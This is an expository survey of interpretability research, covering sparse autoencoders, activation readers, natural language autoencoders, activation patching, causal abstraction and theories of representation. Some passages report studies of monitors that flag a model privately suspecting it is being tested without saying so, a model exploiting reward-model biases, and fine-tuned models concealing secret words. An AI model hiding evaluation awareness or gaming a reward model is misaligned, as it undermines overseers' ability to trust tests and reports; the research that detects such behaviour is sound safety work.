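Some researchers doubt that a separate dictionary is necessary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, looked tangled because the tools for studying them were weak and the architecture had fixable flaws. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons in language models to detect harmful text. They chose the neurons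 by the examples that activated them most, automated descriptions and effects on the output. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Working with neurons removes the uncertainty about the dictionary, but a neuron's name can still mislead in the same ways as an SAE feature's name.

### A new seed and a new dictionary

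An SAE's dictionary also depends on the random numbers it starts from. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 per cent of their features. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty were more stable across seeds than those that keep only the k largest feature strengths.

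Two SAEs may learn different dictionaries that contain the same information. Suppose one SAE finds the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both pairs span the same plane, and we can calculate the projections on one pair from the projections on the other. A claim that the model's activations vary within this plane would hold for both SAEs, but a claim that (1, 0) is the model's "honesty feature" would not, because the second SAE has no such feature. Researchers can check whether a claim depends on the particular SAE by training several, though this multiplies the compute required.

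### Teaching a model to read activations

A feature name is usually a few words long, and an activation may contain many features at once. LatentQA, a method from Pan and colleagues, instead trains a language model to answer questions about activations. For training, the researchers need conversations in which they already know the answer. In one example, a user asks an assistant to use its next response to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The researchers save the activations and pair them with a question about how the assistant will engage the user and the correct answer, which mentions quantum paradoxes.

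The model that answers, which we call the reader, receives the activations in place of ordinary token vectors, followed by the question. Training adjusts its weights to make the correct answer more likely. Karvonen and colleagues also train their readers, called activation oracles, on other tasks, such as classifying the text or predicting the words near where the activation came from.

These readers are convenient but can be hard to check. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some, rewording a question changed the scores by as much as 10 per cent in either direction. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one reader produced a made-up explanation about making a brand name memorable. A reader can also guess from the question. If we ask whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the reader can produce a plausible answer using little information from the activation.

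### Guessing from the text

A reader model can also answer questions about activations correctly by working out what the original text was. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. A LatentQA reader based on Llama 3.1 8B had an average accuracy of 0.64. Llama 3.1 8B also scored 0.64 when given only the text and the question. For Ministral 8B, accuracy was 0.61 with the reader and 0.68 with the text alone.

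Next, they trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations at layer 15, and had an ordinary Llama model answer the questions from the reconstruction. This two-step method did at least as well as the reader on four of the six kinds of question. The reader's accuracy therefore gives us no reason to think it does more than recover the text and answer from it, though it may work differently. We already have the text, so a tool for studying a model's internals should tell us something that comes from the model rather than the text.

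Li and colleagues trained a target model on biographies of invented people and asked a reader model about them. When each person's details fitted the stereotypes of their name, the reader identified the right country 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among people, this fell to 3 per cent. When they invented the details too, the reader scored zero on all six questions, even though the target model had learned the answers.

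The zero is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because the facts may have been hard to extract from those activations by any method. In a later version with at most ten possible answers to each question, even a linear probe on the target's activations was only 18 to 38 per cent accurate.

The reverse experiment is more convincing. The reader was trained on facts about the invented people and the target model was not, so the target's activations could not contain those facts. The reader still answered between 12 and 45 per cent of the questions correctly, depending on the subject. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses from a small set, but the higher figures suggest that the reader identified a name from the activations and added facts from its own training, rather than only translating the activations.

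### Descriptions that rebuild the activation

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the method that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4.6, need neither questions nor known answers. A reader writes a description z of an activation h, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild h from z. The reader's reward is

−‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where ĥ(z) is the rebuilt activation. Both models first learn from activations paired with summaries of the text that produced them. Reinforcement learning then favours descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, with a penalty for moving too far from the original style. In the tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

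A false description can still produce a good reconstruction. Suppose the reader and reconstructor handle cats and dogs perfectly, and then both swap the meanings of the words "cat" and "dog". The reconstructions and the reward stay the same, but every description of a cat or dog is now false. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general point that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still wrongly explain what the activation does.

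There is some evidence against such a private code. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. But in some early experiments that skipped the training on summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved.

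False details are a bigger problem. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They split each description into separate claims and had a language model compare the claims with the source text.

| Model | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text (%) | Correct choice among ten continuations (%) |
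|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 96.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3 | 98.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4 | 99.0 |

The last column shows how often a language model could use the description to identify how the text actually continued. The descriptions were therefore informative even though most of their claims failed the check. In one case, the source gave the real name of a performer, Jonn Hart. The description contained three wrong names but correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name.

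The middle column probably overstates how often NLAs are wrong about the activation, because a model may be planning to write something that isn't in the text yet. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Descriptions of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which the source text alone would not support, and the model then ended its second line with "rabbit". But planning can't explain descriptions that give one person three incompatible names.

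Lek and colleagues also trained three NLAs and found that unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same. The two groups used different models and checked claims differently, but neither found that training for better reconstruction made the descriptions more truthful.

### A true description without a reward

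A description can also be true and useful without increasing the reward. Lek and colleagues imagine an activation that is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). Without a description, the reconstructor might guess (1, 0), giving a squared error of 0, 4, 2 or 2, which averages 2. If a description correctly says that the activation is horizontal, only (1, 0) and (−1, 0) remain. The same guess then has an error of 0 or 4, which still averages 2, and no other guess of length 1 does better. The description therefore adds nothing to the reward, even though it rules out half the possibilities.

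The proposed alternative, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the activation, and the reconstructor uses the description to help remove it. For example, a noisy version of (1, 0) might lie halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1). A description of the original as horizontal would identify it as (1, 0) and so improve the reconstruction. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. It reduces the problem but doesn't remove the cause, because it still rewards descriptions that help predict activations, whether or not they are true.

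A score for the whole description also doesn't show which of its claims are true. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to find out by deleting one claim at a time. On average, removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to judge any single claim. Two rough guides worked better. Claims were more often true when they described the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

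### Signs of something beyond the text

Models with secrets offer a better test of whether a reader can find information that comes from the model. Researchers have fine-tuned models to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), NLAs trained on the original models named the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions in the fine-tuned models. This is promising, but a reader could also have guessed the word by recovering the hints in the text.

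Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied NLAs to the difference between the fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's. If both models read the same text, subtraction removes much of what their activations share, including information about the words. The method recovered the secret word for most of the models, but it can miss part of a difference. When the researchers built activations by adding and subtracting word vectors, as in an analogy, the descriptions mostly named the result and rarely mentioned the subtracted word.

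NLAs also did well in the chocolate audit, where an auditor with an NLA could discover that the model was exploiting reward-model biases without access to any of the model's training data. But the reader had started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it contained its own knowledge of the fake documents. It sometimes named the invented study behind them when the prompt was only a general question. The reader may have supplied this from memory, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

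Whether a description came from the reader's memory or from the activation matters a great deal for a claim about what that activation represents, though hardly at all for an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, because the reader's memory came from the model. There is some evidence that the activation played a part. Descriptions from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned the individual biases but not the idea of reward-model bias, and memory alone wouldn't explain that difference.

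The claim that Claude Opus 4.6 privately suspected it was being tested raises the same question. For each conversation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the descriptions of activations at 50 random tokens for this suspicion. They found it in 4 per cent of ordinary coding conversations, and in more than 5 per cent of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a test in its responses. But the model that wrote the descriptions could have reconstructed a text that looked like an exam and inferred from that text that Claude was being tested.

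To test this, the researchers added a direction associated with being evaluated to the model's activations, or subtracted it. In all six evaluations, the suspicions became more common when they added the direction and less common when they subtracted it. The measure therefore probably responds to something in the model, although changing the activations can also change the response that the reader describes. The researchers advise using the measure to compare situations, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

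### Monitors in use

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both changed their research plans, partly in response to what these tools can and can't do. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had long hoped to explain models fully by splitting them into interpretable components. A full explanation has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

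That is a reasonable position given the error rates. A monitor can be useful if its descriptions usually get the theme right, because a person or another system can examine the conversations it flags. An investigation into why a model misbehaved depends more on the details, so the descriptions work best there as leads to check. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to suspect its training data. They searched the data and found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

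## Do interventions settle what a component represents?

Researchers can check a label or description of an activation by changing the activation and seeing whether the model behaves as the label implies. If a component's activation encodes where the Eiffel Tower is, copying that activation into a run about the Colosseum should move the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris". This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching.

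### Three runs of the model

Zhang and Nanda set out the steps in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023):

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the answer.
3. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" again, but replace one component's activation with the one saved in the first run. The later layers then compute as usual.

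One replacement rarely flips the answer completely, so researchers often measure the logit difference, which here is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Suppose it is 4 in the first run, −4 in the second and 0 in the third. The patch has then moved the difference by 4 of the 8 points that separate the two prompts, or 50 per cent.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation. The second and third runs differ only in the replaced activation, so the replacement must have caused any change in the output. A probe can succeed on information that later layers don't use, but patching that information wouldn't change the output. However, the result doesn't show what the component carried, which could have been the tower's location, its name or just the word "Paris".

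### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a more demanding test. We write down a simple algorithm with named steps and propose which part of the network corresponds to each step. The network implements the algorithm if swapping one of those parts always has the same effect on the output as swapping the corresponding step.

Take a network that reports whether three bits a, b and c contain an odd number of ones. It might use this algorithm:

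m = 1 if a and b differ, otherwise 0

output = 1 if m and c differ, otherwise 0

Suppose we think a certain group of units holds m. We run the network on (0, 0, 0) and copy in those units' activations from a run on (1, 0, 1). The network normally outputs 0 for both inputs, because each contains an even number of ones. But m is 1 for the second input, and combining it with the first input's c, which is 0, gives 1. The algorithm therefore predicts an output of 1, which neither run produced on its own. If the units carried only the second run's final answer, the output would stay at 0.

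Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a score of 100 per cent makes the algorithm a faithful account of the network under the swaps researchers tried. They report scores of around 85 per cent in earlier work on how the language model Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task.

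### Two pathways to one answer

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network for which a common test accepts three different circuits. The input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. The network therefore outputs X, and either pathway alone would produce the same output.

To test a proposed circuit, researchers often keep its components, set everything outside it to zero, and check whether the output stays the same. If we keep only A, then B is 0 and the output equals A, which equals X. If we keep only B, the output again equals X. Keeping both changes nothing. So {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass, and only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 when X is 1.

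Choosing the smallest circuit that passes doesn't help. {A} and {B} are equally small, and the rule would exclude {A, B}, the only complete description of the network. Setting A or B directly does separate the three:

| Test | Real network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

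The circuit {B} leaves A out, so it wrongly predicts that setting A to 1 will have no effect. Setting A to 1 here is an interchange intervention, because A takes that value when X is 1.

Ablating one component of the full network at a time would lead to the opposite mistake. When X is 1 and we set A to 0, B keeps the output at 1, and A does the same when we set B to 0. Each component therefore looks unnecessary, even though removing both changes the output.

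*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on mice that used the same logic. While a mouse waits to move, neurons on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the waiting period ended. The comparison suggested that the two sides were partly redundant and that one could restore the other.

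Finding the right combination is harder in a language model. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and a backup may involve more than two heads.

### Layers that compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found such backups in a seven-billion-parameter language model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and, one layer at a time, replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. They then measured how much each later layer added to the score of the token the model originally favoured.

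In their examples, replacing one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute substantially more. It also made some late MLP layers, which normally lower the favoured token's score, lower it less. These effects were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

Ablating a layer that adds 10 points to a token's score lowers the final score by only 3 if later layers restore the other 7. A researcher who ranked layers by the effect of ablating them would place this one below a layer that adds 4 points, none of which later layers restore. McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important components may also be the ones whose removal affects the network's output least.

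We can detect this compensation by measuring a layer's direct effect, which is what it adds to the score while everything else stays fixed, and its total effect, which is how much the score falls when the later layers can respond. The direct effect is easy to estimate because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variation in how much the later layers compensated.

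It is unclear why models learn to do this. One earlier suggested cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it.

An ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' song, but permanently damaging it disrupted the song only temporarily. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions that depended on its input. In both birds and language models, the measured effect depends on how the rest of the system responds. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. Showing what it does requires predicting which later quantities should change and which should stay the same.

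### Activating a dormant direction

Swapping a component's whole activation replaces everything it carries. To test one piece of information, researchers swap only the projection onto a direction v of length 1:

h′ = h + (v·hₛ − v·h)v

Here h is the activation researchers are changing and hₛ is the activation from the other run. They often find v by training it to be a direction whose swap produces the desired output.

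Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this search can find a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Their example is a network that copies a number x:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit has no connection to the output, the second is always 0, and the third carries x to the output. We run the network on x = 1 and replace the activation's projection onto v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the projection from a run on x = 5. This adds (2, 2, 0) to the activation (1, 0, 1), giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if v had carried x.

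But the third unit is still 1. The first unit normally affects nothing, but its value differs between the two runs. The swap used that difference to switch on the second unit, which is 0 for every real input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The task was again to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the name that appears only once. To choose the right name, the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers searched for one direction that carried this information in the MLP at layer 8 and another in the residual stream just after that layer. An earlier study had found that the MLP contributed little to the task. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, in per cent. Above 100, the model tended to prefer the wrong name.

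| What they swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| That direction, minus the part that the relevant later weights cannot read | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, so this MLP doesn't seem to carry the information normally. The researchers found a more effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

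In a larger model, GPT-2 XL, similar swaps changed the answers to factual prompts, such as from "Paris" to "Rome". Again, the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the unread part of the direction or swapped the whole MLP activation. This may explain why a well-known method for editing facts works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

### Illusion or discovery?

Wu and colleagues object that Makelov and colleagues' test can reject a correct direction. In the copying network, the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is clearly right. Removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this new direction changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20 per cent of the effect remains.

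This figure comes from leaving the remaining vector shorter than length 1. If we rescale it to length 1, the output is 5 and the correct direction passes. But the misleading direction also passes after the same rescaling, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer would swap the directions' roles.

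The two groups also disagree about the results for GPT-2 small. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with 74.8 per cent for the direction in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues got similar results and consider the MLP result a failure to find anything. They point out that moving the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50 per cent in the model's preference for that name, without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that such an effect matters even if the answer stays the same, because several components often contribute to the same task and three with effects this large would be enough to change the answer.

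Wu and colleagues conclude that dormant directions are facts about the network, not illusions. They are right that the network would respond to such a swap, and someone who only wants to steer the model could use one. But researchers usually want to know how the model processes ordinary inputs. Swapping a whole component at least puts it in a state it reaches on some real input, whereas the copying network never reaches (3, 2, 1). Swapping this MLP's whole activation is therefore better evidence about whether it normally carries the names' positions.

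### Noise, swaps and scores

The results of patching also depend on how researchers design the comparison. They can add random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" instead of replacing the words with "Colosseum", then see which saved activations restore the answer "Paris". Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring several neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which seemed to locate the fact. The peak was two to five times lower when they swapped the words.

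Noise may give misleading results because the model never saw such inputs in training. On the task with two names, certain heads in GPT-2 small normally give 58 per cent of their attention to the right name. After a swap, they attended in the same way to the other name. After noise, they gave 26 per cent of their attention to one name and 21 per cent to the other. Restoring the heads that normally guide them recovered the whole logit difference after a swap, but only 49 per cent of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words where possible, but they don't claim that every result from noise is wrong.

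The choice of metric also affects which components an intervention identifies. Some heads lower the score of the right name, so restoring them should make the model do worse. But swapping the names had already reduced the right name's probability to 0.03 on average, so it couldn't fall by more than that on average. Restoring one such head lowered the probability by 0.022, just short of the 0.027 that would have counted as an effect, and the researchers detected the head only with other metrics, such as the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference for this reason. However, it also picks up small shifts that never change an answer, and Wu and colleagues object to the MLP result on those grounds.

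Different swaps can also reveal different parts of a mechanism. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the repeated name, they detected at most one of the three main heads that copy the right name into the answer. When they changed the two names at the start of the sentence, almost every method found all three. A head that isn't detected in one patching experiment may therefore still be part of the circuit.

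### When the map does the work

Causal abstraction also requires a map that specifies which activations correspond to which steps of the algorithm. Most researchers use linear maps, such as projection onto a direction, but the definition allows any map. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that without limits on the map, researchers can match almost any network to any algorithm.

For example, in the odd-number task, the first algorithm compares a and b, then compares the result with c. A rival algorithm compares b and c, then compares the result with a. If we take the intermediate result from the run on (1, 0, 0) and put it into the run on (0, 0, 0), the output should be 1 under the first algorithm and 0 under the rival.

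Suppose the map for the first algorithm is a lookup table. It identifies both inputs from their activations, looks up the values the swap should give, m = 1 and c = 0, and inserts the activation the network has for (1, 0, 0). The network then outputs 1. The rival algorithm's table inserts the activation for (0, 0, 0), and the network outputs 0. Both algorithms score 100 per cent, regardless of how the network computes its answer.

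This example also illustrates the assumptions the proof needs. Different inputs must produce different activations, or the table couldn't identify them. Some activation at that layer must lead to each possible output. And the network must give the same answers as the algorithm when nobody intervenes. In practice, flexible maps can succeed even when the last condition isn't met. Sutter and colleagues trained maps on language models with random weights, which can't do the task with two names, and still reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

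A powerful probe can similarly learn a task by itself, and the usual response in both cases is to restrict the map. A linear map can't act as a lookup table for a large and varied set of inputs. But if a network stores a step of the algorithm non-linearly, researchers who use only linear maps may reject the right algorithm, and allowing more complicated maps brings back the original problem. Restricting the map to linear ones therefore assumes that networks store information linearly, and researchers need separate evidence for that.

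Even the simplest linear map can give a wrong result, as Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction did. Running the same search on random networks would show how much of the score comes from the search itself.

### Many circuits, perhaps one mechanism

Researchers can try every candidate explanation of a network with only a few units. Méloux and colleagues did this in 2025 and found that many different circuits and algorithms passed the usual tests for the same network. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many incompatible circuits remained even among those that reproduced the network's behaviour and were as small as possible. Some random networks also had several explanations.

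Different circuits aren't necessarily evidence of different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with "D". They grouped tokens into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a fifth, mixed condition. They ran an automated circuit search three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

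The circuits for common and rare tokens contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences don't show that the models copied rare words in a special way. Connections that the search selected for only one frequency band also helped with tokens from the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most bands shared were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between common and rare tokens also worked. Repeated searches within one band returned different circuits, so much of the variation probably came from the search.

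To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In the six models where direct ablations had confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components, the tests found the difference. The main experiment could still have missed small effects, or differences between individual features inside a component.

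Another common way of testing circuits would have hidden this pattern. It keeps every outgoing connection from the circuit's components, including those the search rejected. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

The shared connections are the best evidence for a single mechanism. Good performance on every kind of input doesn't establish one, because in the network with two pathways, {A} and {B} both work for every input but share no connections. Keeping only their overlap would leave an empty circuit, which fails. In the larger Pythia models, by contrast, the shared connections accounted for nearly all of the performance.

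Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. This should remove much of the noise, but it could miss a backup pathway. The search tests connections one at a time and removes those whose removal barely changes the output. In the network with two pathways, it would remove whichever pathway it tested first and keep the other. The majority rule would keep only the pathway that happened to survive more often, and we would still have to set A and B directly to discover that the network uses both.

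## What theory is needed to justify claims about representations?

Suppose a probe for truth is accurate, outperforms probes trained on a hundred random networks, and finds a direction that changes the model's answer as expected when we swap it. Before we can conclude that the model represents truth, we still have to say what representing something requires and ask whether a different account of the model could explain the same results.

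Philosophers have no strong consensus on what representation is. But according to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, many explanations that rely on it have a common core. In these explanations, an internal state has some relation to the world, such as a correlation, that the system can use. The state also takes part in the system's internal processing, and the relation and the processing together help the system perform a task.

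### Using information and getting it wrong

Imagine that BERT, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. The example comes from Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, which points out that such an explanation already assumes that BERT represents parts of speech and can get them wrong. Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property:

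- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

An accurate probe meets the first criterion. The second requires a selective edit that reduces this information and makes the model perform worse. Nobody knows how the later layers read the information, so Harding requires the edit to make every plausible probe less certain. The plausible probes could be, for example, all accurate linear probes that are no larger than necessary. Which probes count as plausible is still an open problem.

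An activation misrepresents a property if it leads later layers to treat the input as having a property it lacks. In the example, we could shift the activation for "waltzes" from "verb" towards "noun" and see whether BERT then accepts the sentence.

Yetman proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state to represent a feature, and leaves open whether all four are necessary. The state has to carry information about the feature, and the system has to be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it has to enable behaviour that is related to the feature and robust to small changes in circumstances. The state also has to play a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it represents the streets and not the ink, because someone who navigates with it does nothing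 related to ink.

Yetman cites an Othello model as evidence that some models rely on representations. The model's training games left out a quarter of the possible continuations, yet it still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time on ordinary games. It could not have done this by looking up memorised games. This is good evidence of robust behaviour, but it doesn't show which internal state is responsible, and Yetman accepts that such tests are suggestive rather than conclusive.

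Harding argues that activations represent a property relative to a particular task, because an experiment always tests them on a specific task. Yetman objects that this explains too little. If I have a map of Toronto, it should help explain how I get between any two points in the city, not only how I made one trip.

Harding and Yetman also disagree about error. Harding requires that a representation can be wrong, because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Yetman replies that someone who reads an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who uses only the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about all the other streets. These cases show that accuracy doesn't always lead to success or inaccuracy to failure, which Harding accepts, but they don't show that a state could represent something it could never be wrong about.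 Dropping the condition would also create a practical problem. If BERT's state merely correlates with verbs, we have no grounds for calling its activation on "waltzes" a mistake rather than an exception to the correlation.

Claims about belief must meet conditions beyond those in either list. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats a separate condition for misrepresentation as redundant for its purposes, but it requires a model's beliefs to be accurate, used by the model, logically coherent and represented uniformly across subjects. The truth probes that did worse than chance on negated statements would fail the coherence requirement.

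A network's operations also affect what it can use. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that relations between activations represent relations between things only if some operation exploits them. A transformer's attention computes dot products between vectors, so it can use how close two activations are. A recurrent network that compresses its input into one state vector has no such operation. A similarity analysis might find activations arranged like a map in both networks, but only the transformer could use the distances as distances.

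### What counts as a world model

Researchers often make the more ambitious claim that a network has a "world model". Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, a network has one if it represents the current state of some part of the world, whether or not it can simulate what would happen next. One of their examples is a network from 2017 that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron in that network tracked whether the review was positive.

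Let w be the state of the world, including the reviewer's feelings. The reviewer turns it into a text α(w), and the network turns the text into an activation f₁(α(w)). The network contains a world model if there are two simple functions, g and φ, for which

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

In the example, g picks out one neuron and φ is a person's judgement of how the reviewer felt. Both have to be simple. Otherwise we could choose any function g, however strange, and call its output a model of the world.

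Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is learned only if no equally simple function could extract it from the input. Decodable geography is therefore weak evidence, because patterns of word use already contain much of that information. A world model is emergent only if no simple function could extract it from the output, because a network trained to report sentiment would obviously contain sentiment somewhere. It is causal only if it predicts how some aspect of the output changes. The sentiment neuron met this condition, since the network wrote positive text when researchers fixed the neuron's value at one and negative text when they fixed it at zero.

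This definition replaces one vague question with several testable ones. But the answers depend on which functions we count as simple, so two researchers with the same data could disagree about whether a network has a world model. The equation also holds only approximately in real networks, which may combine a world model with unrelated rules of thumb.

### What the evidence can single out

Joshi and colleagues borrow three terms from statistics and causal inference. An estimand is the quantity that would answer our question if we could calculate it exactly. If we ask whether a model uses information about truth, the estimand might be the average change in the model's answers when we alter that information. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that we can't distinguish using our evidence. An estimand is identifiable if we can determine its value from the evidence, even though several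 hypotheses with that value may remain.

Which hypotheses we can tell apart depends on what we do to the system. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. We can tell them apart with a magnet, but not by looking at them or weighing them.

As described earlier, two SAEs can divide the same information into different features, which affects what happens when we edit a feature. Suppose a model's activations depend on how much speech (s) and how much music (m) a recording contains. One SAE finds the features s and m. Another finds s + m and s − m, and reconstructs the activations equally well. For a recording with s = 3 and m = 1, the second SAE's features are 4 and 2. If someone labels the first of these "speech" and raises it from 4 to 6, the activations now correspond to s = 4 and m = 2, so the edit adds music as well as speech.

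The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. A linear classifier can detect speech equally well from either pair of features, because s is half their sum. Joshi and colleagues suggest that classification needs only this weak kind of identification, while steering may require identifying the group of dimensions that a concept occupies. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual features.

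### Seeing, doing and imagining

Causal questions also differ in the evidence they need. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, arranged them on a ladder with three rungs: what goes with what, what happens if we change something, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself justify claims on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that refuses harmful requests:

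| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
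| Counterfactual | On a prompt that got past the safeguards, what change would have caused a refusal? | This change would have caused a refusal on this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

The first rung concerns p(refusal | h), the probability of refusal when we observe the activation h. The second concerns p(refusal | do(h := h̃)), the probability of refusal when we set the activation to h̃. The two can differ greatly. For example, an early layer might detect a dangerous topic and pass that information both to the layer we are probing and, by another route, to the output. The probed layer would then predict refusal perfectly, but changing its activation would not affect whether the model refuses.

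Researchers can test some counterfactual claims about a network by rerunning it on the same prompt with one activation changed and everything before it identical. For these claims, Joshi and colleagues seem too pessimistic in describing counterfactuals as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to test, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. To answer that, we need to know which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm, and what should stay fixed when we make it.

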